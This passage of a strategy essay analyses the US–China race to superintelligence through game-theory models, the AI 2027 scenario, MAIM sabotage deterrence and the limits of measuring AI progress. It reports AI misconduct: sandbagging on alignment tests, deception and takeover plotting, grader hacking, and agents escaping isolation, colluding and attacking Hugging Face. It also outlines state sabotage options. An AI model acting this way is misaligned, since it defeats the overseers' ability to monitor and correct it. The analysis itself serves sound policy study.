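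The model gives advocates of racing some support, because a leader with a larger lead can take more safety precautions. But enmity matters as much as the lead. In the two-team example, halving the enmity raised the leader's safety as much as doubling its lead would have. A government that openly plans to impose its will on the loser gives its rival reason to see defeat as a disaster, which pushes *e* towards 1.

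In *Racing to the Precipice*, teams are safest when they know nothing about any team's capability, including their own. Armstrong and colleagues call this the curse of too much information. They don't conclude that secrecy is always best, since it can get in the way of the trust that an agreement needs. By contrast, in a 2026 model by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms choose how fast to advance, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace. Both results can be right, because the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose once and cannot make agreements, so they can use information only to compete.

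The model also treats every precaution as a loss of speed, although an AI system that tampers with its tests is a worse product and a worse weapon. It assumes that teams know exactly how much danger they create by cutting corners. A government that underestimated the danger would cut more corners than the model predicts, and vice versa.

### What a slower pace could gain

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds the length of the race to the analysis. In its model, three companies race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They take 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If a common rule limited the share of compute each company could spend on making AI more capable, they would take 69 months, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 4%. Requiring each company to spend a quarter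 of its compute on safety, while leaving them free to race, would lower it only to 54%.

Each company races partly to win the prize for arriving first and partly because it bears only a share of the danger its speed creates. In the main version of the model, the prize is the larger cause. If only one company holds back, this achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow down only partly.

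These figures are illustrative. Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from the AI Futures Project, whose staff are unusually worried about AI. Heset the strength of the competition so that the companies would put half their compute into research. He also models companies, which a government can bind with one rule, whereas nobody can impose a rule on both Washington and Beijing. With a 25% chance of catastrophe at full speed, the prize explains less of the gap, though still a large part of it.

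A simpler two-country model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) shows how a large prize can tempt a country to race despite the danger. A country that races and wins has an 85% chance of avoiding catastrophe, while a winner that observed a moratorium would be completely safe. Winning safely is worth 1, losing safely is worth 1 − *W*, and catastrophe is worth 0, so *W* is the advantage of winning. Suppose two equally capable countries would each have an even chance of winning if both held back, but either could guarantee victory by racing alone. Holding back is worth 1 − *W*/2 and racing alone is worth 0.85, so racing alone is the better choice if *W* is above 0.3. At *W* = 0.5, for example, a country would accept a 15% chance of catastrophe to turn an even chance of winning into a certain win.

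### The two endings of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* follows one company, OpenBrain, through this choice in a story that splits into two endings in October 2027. OpenBrain's best model, Agent-4, is misaligned because its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks and could reward honesty only where someone could check it. The safety team notices that adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its performance on some alignment tasks, almost as if it had been doing them badly on purpose. Probes of its internal activity also suggest that it is preoccupied with deception and takeover, but they sometimes give false alarms. Nobody has proof, and the leading Chinese company, DeepCent, is only two months behind.

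In the race ending, OpenBrain keeps using Agent-4, which builds a successor loyal to itself. Superintelligence arrives in December 2027, and the story ends with human extinction.

In the slowdown ending, a committee of company and government officials votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess. OpenBrain locks the memory that half a million copies of Agent-4 share, and researchers question isolated copies about their earlier work. The copies contradict each other, which gives the company enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read. Safer-1 is also misaligned, but it can't plot without the staff noticing. It makes AI research only 20 times faster, whereas Agent-4 could make it 70 times faster, and by December DeepCent has caught up.

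OpenBrain regains its lead only because the president uses emergency powers to give it most of the compute of five other American companies. This raises its share of the world's AI compute from 20% to 50%, about five times DeepCent's share. OpenBrain builds a superintelligence, Safer-4, in April 2028, four months later than in the race ending.

Even the slowdown ending includes a handoff. AI systems have written most of the tests and the argument that Safer-4 is safe, and the human researchers can't keep up. Some researchers beg for more time, but OpenBrain continues because DeepCent is close behind. Safer-4 turns out to be aligned, and a small committee ends up with enormous power. The researchers' main advantage over those in the race ending is that they could inspect the early models that led to Safer-4.

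China fares worse. DeepCent suspects that its own model is misaligned but can't slow down without falling further behind. The Communist Party therefore chooses an alignment method that is expected to reduce performance only slightly, and the method fails. DeepCent's next model gains the leadership's trust, then secretly offers to betray China in exchange for a share of the resources in space. The plot illustrates a result of the 2013 model, in which the less capable team has more reason to take risks.

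The scenario is not evidence that events would go this way. Its authors wrote the slowdown ending by asking how people might most plausibly stay in control from the same starting point. They say this ending makes optimistic technical assumptions about alignment. They think slowing down was the better choice, but they don't recommend either course.

### Burning the lead

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain uses its lead to work on safety and loses the lead as a result. Marsh's Plan B, which he also calls "burn the lead", would deliberately use up a larger lead in the same way. The country would build the most capable systems it could still control, then pause while those systems worked on alignment. It would build more capable ones only when the research had succeeded or the rival was about to catch up.

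Gan's model gives a rough estimate of how much the pause might reduce the danger. Safety research builds up knowledge, and in his calibration a year of it cuts the danger at every later stage to 36% of what it would have been, while six months cuts it to about 60%. Gan chose the rate of learning so that a 12-month pause would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%, a target he took from the AI Futures Project, so the model is not evidence that a real pause would achieve this. It does show that the strategy depends on safety research producing knowledge, because otherwise a pause would only lengthen the time people live with dangerous systems.

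A country also has to keep some of its lead for the most dangerous period, and Gan puts three quarters of the danger in the last three months of an 18-month takeoff. A leader that had used up its lead by then would have to race its rival through those months. The American lead in released models is six to eight months, shorter than the year that Marsh's Plan B calls for, and a government that misjudged its lead could pause for too long or too briefly.

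Competition at home can shorten the usable lead further. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) describes a world where two other American companies are only a month behind OpenBrain. If OpenBrain stopped for six months to make its systems safe, those companies would pass it long before DeepCent did. The government would have to stop all three or merge them, as it effectively does in *AI 2027*.

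Kokotajlo doubts that a few months would be enough for the safety work in any case. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), he says he expects several halts on the way to superintelligence, with some training runs restarted from scratch. A safer model may also need a longer training run, however clever its developers are. He thinks the work will probably take more than a year, and that people working alone might not finish it in a decade.

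### What models have done so far

Tests can reassure a government only if the systems behave the same way outside them. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked whether each came from a test or from ordinary use. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, while the human baseline was 0.92. A model that can recognise a test when asked doesn't necessarily behave better during one. But a misaligned model would need to recognise tests in order to hide its aims, and current models are much more capable than those of 2025.

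Models have also pursued good scores in ways their developers did not intend. *AI 2027* cites OpenAI researchers who found that models in one of the company's training runs had hacked the grading system. The researchers caught them partly because the models had written "let's hack" in their reasoning. This is encouraging for supervising AI by reading its reasoning, as OpenBrain does with Safer-1, but that method would help much less with a system whose reasoning people couldn't read.

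The most serious public case happened in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. Some of the agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. About 700 of them joined the attack. According to METR, they seem to have done so mainly to find out how the test was scored.

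OpenAI's own report, published the same month, shows how slow human oversight can be. The attack took place from July 11 to 13 and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16, but OpenAI did not find that its agents were probably responsible until July 20. In a race in which AI systems did a year's research every week, a delay that long would matter a great deal.

These agents escaped their isolation, cooperated on a large scale and attacked a real company, although OpenAI had only set them a test. METR's account doesn't suggest that they wanted power for its own sake, and OpenAI contained them once it found out. The incident is good evidence that developers can temporarily lose control of current systems, but weaker evidence about superintelligence, which might have different aims and would be far better at hiding them.

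In September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. A company that shelves a release can still use the model for its own research, and a racing government would be most tempted to remove checks on that research.

In the interview, Rodriguez asked Kokotajlo why developers couldn't learn from each failure, as OpenAI would learn from the Hugging Face incident. He answered that some failures stay hidden until it is too late to correct them. A capable system that realised it was misaligned might behave well until it no longer needed to, so its developers would see no error to learn from.

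### Could alignment keep up?

Some people expect alignment to be easier than this, and AI might do most of the research. Kokotajlo thinks AI systems would more likely than not turn on people under current conditions, but still finds it plausible that a billion human-level AI researchers, thinking 100 times as fast as people, could solve the problem in a few years. Those researchers would already have to be aligned and honest about their results. The slowdown ending avoids part of this difficulty by starting with a misaligned AI researcher whose reasoning people can read.

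EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, describes oversight as a second race, in which more advanced AI will be better both at evading monitors and at building them. As long as people can catch and correct uncooperative behaviour, AI helps them keep up with its growing ability to evade them. If they fall behind, they lose that help and may never get it back. Whether automated alignment research works could therefore depend on how good the monitors are when it begins. A government that removed its checks early to save a few months might lose its best chance of automating the research safely.

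Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 7% under Plan A and 75% under Plan E, in which almost nobody works on the problem. These are one researcher's judgements, but they imply that he thinks time and work can greatly reduce misalignment. If alignment took only weeks to solve, even a small lead would give a government enough time to solve it, and the second exit would be much less dangerous.

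Companies have also shown that they can pause some training despite competition. On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until August 28. At the end of the month, Anthropic said it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. But these pauses lasted only weeks, and both companies paused during the same summer, so neither may have lost much ground to the other. The dangers that prompted the pauses were also visible, unlike the hidden misalignment that Kokotajlo fears.

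The pressure to remove checks also depends on what a government believes about its rival. Rendall and colleagues argue that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence. If they are right, the United States has more time for checks than advocates of racing assume, but it could lose that time if its own racing convinces Beijing that China has to race too.

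## Could the country that is behind turn to sabotage or war?

If Beijing believed the United States was about to win, it could try to stop the American project instead of trying to overtake it. This is Marsh's third exit, escalation towards war. The Chinese government could take this path without wanting a war if it expected waiting to lead to something worse.

### Why a weakening state might fight now

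War is so destructive that two governments could usually both do better by agreeing on the division that fighting would have produced. James Fearon's 1995 article "Rationalist explanations for war" gives the commitment problem as one reason they sometimes fight anyway. A state that is growing stronger can promise to treat its rival generously, but no court can hold it to the promise once it is strong. A rival that expects to grow weaker may therefore start a preventive war while it still has a good chance of winning.

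A simplified version of his argument fits into one inequality. Suppose China and the United States are in dispute over a stake worth 1, such as influence over the world after superintelligence. China's chance of winning a war is *p*₁ today and *p*₂ after the United States has pulled ahead. A war costs China *c* and the United States *d*, both measured as shares of the stake. By fighting today, China can expect *p*₁ − *c*. If China waits, the United States can expect 1 − *p*₂ − *d* from a later war, so it will never leave China more than *p*₂ + *d*. China therefore does better by fighting today, whatever it might negotiate later, if *p*₁ − *c* > *p*₂ + *d*. Rearranged, the condition is:

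*p*₁ − *p*₂ > *c* + *d*

China has reason to fight if waiting would reduce its chance of winning by more than the share of the stake that the two countries together would lose in a war. For example, suppose China has a 50% chance of prevailing now and a 10% chance later, and each side would lose 15% of the stake in a war at either time. Waiting would reduce China's chance by 40 percentage points, which is more than the combined loss of 30%, so China would have reason to fight now.

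| Outcome | China's share | United States' share |
|---|---|---|
| War now | 50% − 15% = 35% | 50% − 15% = 35% |
| War after the United States has pulled ahead | 10% − 15% = −5% | 90% − 15% = 75% |
| The best later settlement China could hope for | 25% | 75% |

The condition holds because China's chance of winning falls by 40 points, which is more than the 30 points lost in total through war. China can expect 35% by fighting now and at most 25% by waiting.

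A promise could avert this war if China believed it. Both countries would prefer any settlement that gave China between 35% and 65% to fighting now. Suppose the US promised China 40% and meant it. Once the US had pulled ahead, it could expect 75% from a war but only 60% from keeping the promise, so a later president would have a reason to break it. China can foresee this and attack before the US pulls ahead.

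Small changes to the numbers can remove the reason for war. If China's later chance of winning fell only to 25%, the United States would be willing to leave it as much as 40% of the total value, which is more than China could get by fighting now. Giving China a share in advance could also help, provided Washington could not take it back. In the example, China would need at least 13% of the total value before the balance of power shifted, as well as the best possible terms afterwards.

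In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Oscar Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests that the United States could constrain itself by writing a rule into the specifications for its AI systems. The rule would require the systems to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build an AI without the same rule. Delaney thinks the United States might be reluctant to accept such a strict limit. Beijing would also need to know that the systems in use had the rule and that training had made them follow it.

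Delaney also points out that a country with a decisive advantage might still suffer great harm from using it, for example if a few Chinese warheads survived. This makes *d* very large in the inequality, and a US promise to leave China alone becomes credible because breaking it would do the US so much harm. The danger of preventive war therefore depends heavily on whether China's leaders think AI could defeat their nuclear deterrent, which Fearon doubts.

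### What each kind of attack could achieve

China could try to slow the American project without starting a war. Most of the writing about this responds to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a 2025 proposal that relies on the threat of sabotage to deter countries from racing to superintelligence. The strength of that threat depends on how much damage China could do.

Espionage is the mildest option. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney thought China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to. A defender of MAIM who replied to their essay counts theft as sabotage because it reduces the leader's advantage. But China has fewer chips to run a stolen model on, and it would have to steal again whenever the Americans built a better one.

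A cyberattack could corrupt a training run or damage the machines. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives reasons to expect that such an attack would only cause a delay. Developers measure a model's performance throughout training, so they would probably notice interference and go back to the last good version. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of its potential targets. AI hardware is more varied than those centrifuges and belongs to several companies, which could switch off the power once they noticed an attack.

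Subtler interference might do more harm. China could plant a backdoor in an American model, or claim that it had, and Delaney thinks either could stop Washington from trusting the model with sensitive work. A decisive advantage would depend on using AI for such work.

Covert sabotage would cause physical damage while leaving some doubt about who was responsible. Delaney imagines Chinese agents hiring American criminals to cut fibre-optic cables, damage grid connections or blow up data centres. He also lists frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers. One severed cable could pass for ordinary crime, but a campaign large enough to set the United States back six months would be much harder to disguise.

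Missile strikes could destroy far more, but the country under attack would still be building new data centres. Suppose American compute doubles every year, so that the US adds as much over the next twelve months as it has today. If strikes destroyed 90% of today's compute but left the supply of new chips intact, the US would return to its present level in about 11 months. It would reach twice that level about six months later than it would have without the strikes. Damage to buildings and power lines would lengthen the delay, and China could strike again, but each new attack would make a wider war more likely.

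The American government could also move the surviving chips to its most important project. In the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, pooling American companies' chips multiplies OpenBrain's compute by two and a half. If Chinese bombing first destroyed 60% of every American company's chips, the same pooling would leave OpenBrain with as much compute as it had before the attack, so China would have failed to slow the project it feared.

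A crisis over Taiwan could have a larger effect because the island makes most of the world's advanced chips. A blockade, or a war that wrecked the factories, would stop American companies from replacing lost chips or adding new ones. China would lose supplies as well, but it already has much less access to the best chips, so the gap in compute would probably stop widening. A crisis would help China most if it came years before superintelligence, because by the time China had clear evidence that an American project was close, the project might already have the chips it needed.

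Beijing also has reasons to seek control of Taiwan that have nothing to do with AI. A war over the island could spread to data centres because, as Delaney notes, an attack on American soil would seem less outlandish once the two countries were already fighting. Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, during its conflict with the United States.

China's most extreme option would be a nuclear attack. Delaney thinks a small number of explosions high in the atmosphere could set American AI back by years, because the electromagnetic pulse would damage power grids and electronics across much of the country. The United States probably could not intercept every missile. But the pulse would also hit water systems and hospitals, and the United States might well retaliate with nuclear weapons. China could threaten such an attack without carrying it out,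 but the threat would be hard to believe unless China's leaders thought they were about to lose everything.

MIRI's essay describes less drastic sabotage in two tabletop exercises, one of them based on *AI 2027*. Teams playing the two countries commonly sabotaged each other's projects in secret, and AI progress slowed but continued. The essay reports no case in which espionage, cyberwarfare or even missile strikes stopped it. Such games are better evidence about the players' beliefs than about real data centres, but the result agrees with the calculations about replacement.

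### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang proposed MAIM in 2025. They reason that a country that alone had superintelligence could dominate all others. Rivals would not trust the leading country's assurances, so they would sabotage its project before it succeeded. If the leader expected this, it would hold back, and both countries would develop AI more slowly. Barnett and Scher's "Threat of Sabotage" scenario is based on the same idea.

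The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could retaliate. Under MAIM, by contrast, a country strikes before its rival's project succeeds. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. Hendrycks and Khoja see MAIM as a way to get through some dangerous years until governments can move to a more stable arrangement.

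They present it as both a forecast and a recommendation. They argue that governments will want to sabotage threatening projects anyway, so making the process predictable would be safer. They recommend that each government explain which projects would alarm it and how its responses would escalate. Each should also avoid hardening its own data centres in ways that look like preparation for a bid for dominance, and accept inspections so the other side can check.

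Wildeford and Delaney think AI projects lack most of the features that make it possible to deter nuclear attacks. A missile launch is unmistakable, and the victim usually knows who fired. AI research advances in small steps, partly out of sight, and the victim of an AI-run cyberattack might never learn who was behind it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this objection judges MAIM by the standards of retaliation. They argue that a government can expect sabotage without knowing who will do it. Their reply addresses attribution, but a saboteur still has to decide when a project has gone too far.

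#### Where is the red line?

Hendrycks has proposed fully automated AI research as one red line, with thousands of AI systems designing their successors without people. MIRI objects that this is almost the last possible moment to react. It also expects the change to be gradual, so a rival could not clearly say at any single point that the other country had crossed the line. An earlier line would have difficulties too. A model trained to be good at programming will probably also be better at AI research, and developers can improve it considerably after its main training run, but even they cannot reliably predict what it will be able to do.

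MIRI also argues that the proposal is circular. A government needs inspections to see whether its rival has crossed the line, and it is supposed to get those inspections by threatening sabotage. But it can't credibly threaten to respond to something it can't see.

According to Hendrycks and Khoja, in most projections automated research takes months or years to reach superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to act. They add that a deterrent can be vague. For example, American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no country has tested that threshold by taking down the US power grid. If talks failed to settle what was unacceptable, early and limited sabotage would show the other side that it had gone too far.

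The power grid example only partly supports them. Everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas an AI company could automate most of its research without any visible event. A vague threshold does less harm when both sides can see how close they are to it. MIRI would set the threshold earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centres, which outsiders can observe more easily. That would affect far more of the ordinary AI industry, and a country that threatened to bomb chip factories years before superintelligence would find it harder to persuade anyone that it was acting in self-defence.

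#### Would the damage be enough?

Frontier training needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware in data centres that give off a lot of heat, so Hendrycks and Khoja think companies could not easily hide them underground. Wildeford and Delaney are less sure that this will last, because a determined government might build protected sites or spread a training run across many places. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these measures would take time and money away from AI research, so the threat of sabotage would slow the project even if nobody carried it out.

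Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND raised a more basic problem with the threat of sabotage, in a passage that Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A country that defies the threat and is successfully sabotaged loses only its AI programme, which it would also lose by giving in. If sabotage worked nine times out of ten, a country that defied the threat would still have a one-in-ten chance of superintelligence, while a country that stopped would have none. Judged by these outcomes alone, the threat gives a country little reason to stop.

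Hendrycks and Khoja respond that sabotage would be only a first step. A country that kept racing after being sabotaged several times would reveal its intentions, and its rivals could then justify harsher measures. Threats aimed at automated research could also push that country towards less dangerous methods. This is a reasonable answer to Rehman, but it relies on punishment that goes beyond the AI project. MIRI's essay warns that punishment is usually less stable than making an attempt fail, because each side may keep increasing the harm to the other.

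#### Would anyone carry out the threat?

The United States could threaten retaliation of its own. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China might therefore prefer the possibility of American domination later to a serious risk of nuclear war now. Hendrycks and Khoja use Iran as a comparison, but Iran had no nuclear weapons to deter the United States, while China and the United States can each destroy the other's cities.

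Governments also treat a large training run as normal business and a missile attack on a data centre as an act of war. Hendrycks and Khoja expect this to change as officials grasp what superintelligence could do, and point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right about the direction, but the norm would have to shift before the leader won the race, and the first government to attack a data centre could find that its rival still considered this an act of war.

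Hendrycks and Khoja reasonably argue that many of these objections apply to any race to superintelligence. China could misread American progress and attack even if nobody had proposed MAIM. They also argue that clear warnings and gradual escalation would at least make such an attack less likely to come as a surprise, and that mutual vulnerability gives governments a reason to accept inspections they would otherwise refuse.

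*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience as an alternative to threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter new AI-enabled weapons, however quickly AI advances. A country that could withstand a rival's breakthrough would have less reason to attack to prevent it. Resilience would help less if superintelligence brought the sudden, complete advantage that MAIM's proponents fear.

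### How likely is an attack?

Delaney considers a race in which the United States is ahead and China has to decide whether to interfere. He puts the chance at 70% that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would carry out sabotage that delayed American AI by at least six months. If that happened, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down. Multiplying the three gives a chance of about 25% that MAIM would work as predicted.

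| Outcome | Chance implied by Delaney's estimates |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to become almost powerless | 30% |
| China expects it but does not delay American AI by six months | 28% |
| China causes such a delay and the United States backs down | 25% |
| China causes such a delay and the United States does not back down | 17% |

Marsh's third exit falls mostly in the last row, although some of that row's 17% would be continued racing under cyberattack without open war. Delaney thinks the United States would be more willing to back down if China limited its own AI development in return. If China sabotaged American projects while speeding up its own, it would look like an aggressor seeking dominance. His figures are one researcher's judgements, and they depend on one another, because China would be less likely to attack if it thought the Americans would fight.

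RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) used theories of preventive war to study the same question in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They worked through three scenarios and concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They thought a country was more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from gaining one. RAND's later version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion.

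Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) reports in his newsletter, *Import AI 430*, that in the RAND framework the danger depends on four variables: the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, what the attacker would lose by it, and whether leaders already regard conflict with the rival as inevitable. The expected shift and the attacker's losses correspond to the two sides of Fearon's inequality. An attack that probably wouldn't work would do little to improve the attacker's prospects, however much the attacker fears the future. If leaders think conflict is coming anyway, peace looks less valuable and the losses from starting a war now seem smaller.

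China's leaders may not fear the future enough to attack. Delaney notes that doubt that language models will lead to superintelligence is more common among influential people in China than in the United States. Those who do expect superintelligence may think China can catch up by copying the United States. No two nuclear powers have yet fought a major direct war. To attack, China's leaders would have to accept the familiar danger of nuclear retaliation because they trusted a forecast about a technology nobody has seen.

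Leaders who doubt that AI will be so powerful are less likely to attack, but their doubt could disappear quickly. RAND found that the odds of attack are highest when leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be fast and the first country's advantage to last. Clark warns that advisers who convince governments that AI is enormously powerful may make preventive attacks more likely. But leaders may also need to be convinced of this before they will agree to a deal. An American official who tells Beijing how dangerous superintelligence could be would therefore be wise to propose restraint at the same meeting.

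Clark reports that RAND recommends dispersed, hardened and redundant data centres to make a preventive attack harder. Proponents of MAIM give nearly the opposite advice, because they want each country's projects to stay vulnerable. Once hardening is complete, it makes a successful attack less likely. But while it is under way, the rival can see its chance to attack disappearing, which is the kind of shift in power that leads to preventive war. Hardening also protects a bid for dominance as well as it protects a peaceful laboratory. RAND's advice is therefore safer if the United States acts on it early, before China fears that an American victory is near.

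### Sabotage by the leader

The finding that a country is likelier to attack to preserve a monopoly could also apply to the United States. If it had AGI first, it could expect to lose relative power once China caught up. Suppose it would have a 90% chance of winning a war while it had the monopoly and a 50% chance afterward, and that fighting would again lose each side the equivalent of 15% of what is at stake. The United States could expect 75% of the stakes by fighting at once. China would concede at most 65% to avoid war once it had caught up. The 40-point drop in the chance of winning again exceeds the two sides' combined war losses of 30 points, so the leader could have the same reason to strike first as a country that was falling behind.

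It would also have more evidence than a country acting on a forecast, because it would already have seen what AGI could do. Even so, the United States did not use its nuclear monopoly, which lasted until 1949, to stop the Soviet programme. A similar attack would be far more dangerous today because China has nuclear weapons.

Marsh's Plan B, which calls for a lead of at least a year, relies partly on sabotage below the level of war. Temporarily delaying a rival helps the leader more than the country behind. If the American lead is seven months and sabotage delays China by six, the lead grows to thirteen months, which meets Plan B's target. China would gain much less by delaying the United States for six months if the Americans then built superintelligence anyway. Losing chips would also hurt China more, because US export controls make them harder to replace.

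China could sabotage American projects in return, and a six-month delay would bring the American lead back to seven months. Even with the extra time, American researchers would have to work on alignment while defending their models against theft and tampering, and they would be less free to share what they learned. If Beijing concluded that the sabotage was preparation for American domination, its weaker position could give it a reason to fight before it fell further behind.

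Another danger of secret sabotage, Rendall and colleagues warn, is that a government might enter a confrontation without knowing that hackers had already compromised its systems. The attacker would expect to win because of its hidden access, and the victim would expect to win because it didn't know about that access, so neither would see a reason to give way. The attacker could not correct the victim's mistake by revealing the access, because the victim would then close it. The United States might therefore weaken China's forces considerably without making China any less willing to fight.

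## What can each government know about the other's progress?

A government choosing between racing, attacking and negotiating needs to know how far its rival has got. AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, as Rendall and colleagues point out, so Washington and Beijing could study the same evidence and disagree about which is stronger.

### What outsiders can see

Each government can estimate how much compute the other has. Large data centres show up in satellite images, use a lot of electricity, and depend on chips that have to be manufactured and shipped. Astral Codex Ten estimates that the US has about ten times as much compute as China and that this gives it a lead of one to two years. But tests of released models suggest a lead of only six to eight months, so chip counts may be a poor guide to who has the better models.

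Companies can improve their models without building anything new. The International AI Safety Report, which 30 countries back, published an early update in October 2025 because the field was moving too fast for an annual report. *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2025) explained that the year's gains came largely without bigger training runs. The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from more than 100 fields, rose from about 5% to about 25% in under a year. A government that only watched data centres would have missed most of this progress.

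Released models are easier to study. METR tested models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen without the companies' help, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. But a released model shows only what its developer could do some time ago.

### What stays inside the companies

Companies use their best models internally for weeks or months before the public sees them. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues report in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that Anthropic had Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking skills, for at least six weeks before announcing it. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes three more Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026 and were still unreleased in early November.

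Leaving out such models can hide a change of pace. Anthropic's documentation for its Haiku 5.5 model reported that the company's progress had become 1.7 times as fast. METR later estimated 1.9 times, a higher figure because it included unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at public models could argue that progress had jumped once, at Mythos, and had otherwise not accelerated. An analyst in Beijing who saw only public models might have reached that conclusion.

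Training methods, data and the share of research done by AI are also mostly invisible from outside. Spies could find out some of this. Delaney expects China to watch American projects closely and doubts that American security could prevent it. He thinks China would probably notice an intelligence explosion that took months or years, although a sudden algorithmic breakthrough could surprise it. Beijing would learn more from stolen documents about what a system can do now than about what it will lead to.

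### How well can developers measure their own progress?

A spy who copied every file at an American laboratory would still be as uncertain about its progress as the laboratory itself. One of the best-known measures of progress is METR's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that an AI system is predicted to complete half the time. In January 2026 METR more than doubled the number of tasks in its tests that take people eight hours or more, but only to 31 (METR 2026). By May it was warning that results above 16 hours were unreliable, and the warning remains on METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. These tests might not distinguish a model that could handle 20-hour tasks from one that could handle 200-hour tasks.

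The measure may also exaggerate what AI can do in ordinary work. METR's tasks are clearly specified and a computer can mark them, and METR found that agents do substantially worse when judged on the work as a whole. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts based on such tests with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. It finds that the tasks AI completes there are much shorter than the forecasts imply, and that at OpenAI their length grew far more slowly between June and October 2026. A rival government could therefore reach an alarming or a reassuring conclusion depending on which measure it chose.

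The closest outside look at a developer so far is METR's review of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026. For 11 weeks, METR had access to internal data, including results from unreleased models, and interviewed staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but this estimate is also very uncertain.

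That range matters a great deal in a race. Suppose the United States starts seven months ahead, all its leading companies speed up as much as Anthropic has, and China continues at its old pace. The table shows what the US lead would be after a year.

| Speed of American progress | Time China would need to catch up with the American position |
|---|---|
| 1.3 times the old pace | About 11 months |
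| 2 times | 19 months |
| 3 times | 31 months |

Marsh's Plan B needs a lead of at least a year. On these assumptions, the American government could not be sure it had that lead, even with METR's access.

The companies' own figures are even less reliable. In informal polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and a faster employee doesn't make the whole company faster by the same amount. Experts outside the companies have made large errors too. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

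Measuring trustworthiness is harder than measuring speed, because models that recognise a test sometimes change their behaviour, as Rendall and colleagues note. If a model deliberately did badly on a test of a dangerous skill, a government could misjudge both its own AI and its lead.

### Does each government understand its own companies?

In the United States, most information about advanced AI comes from the companies developing it, which the Trump administration has encouraged to police themselves, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote after METR's review that policymakers have difficulty judging how fast progress is accelerating because most research happens inside the laboratories (post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown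 Calls*, 2026).

Even invited reviewers work on the companies' terms. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful to its conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) explains that in an earlier exercise, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could redact non-public information and withdraw silently before approving its release. METR also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its assessment. A METR employee who worked on the exercise wrote in the blog Planned Obsolescence that evaluators had to justify each question in advance and could not simply ask a company to describe its training in detail. The employee's friend compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owner about unlocked doors instead of looking at the blueprints.

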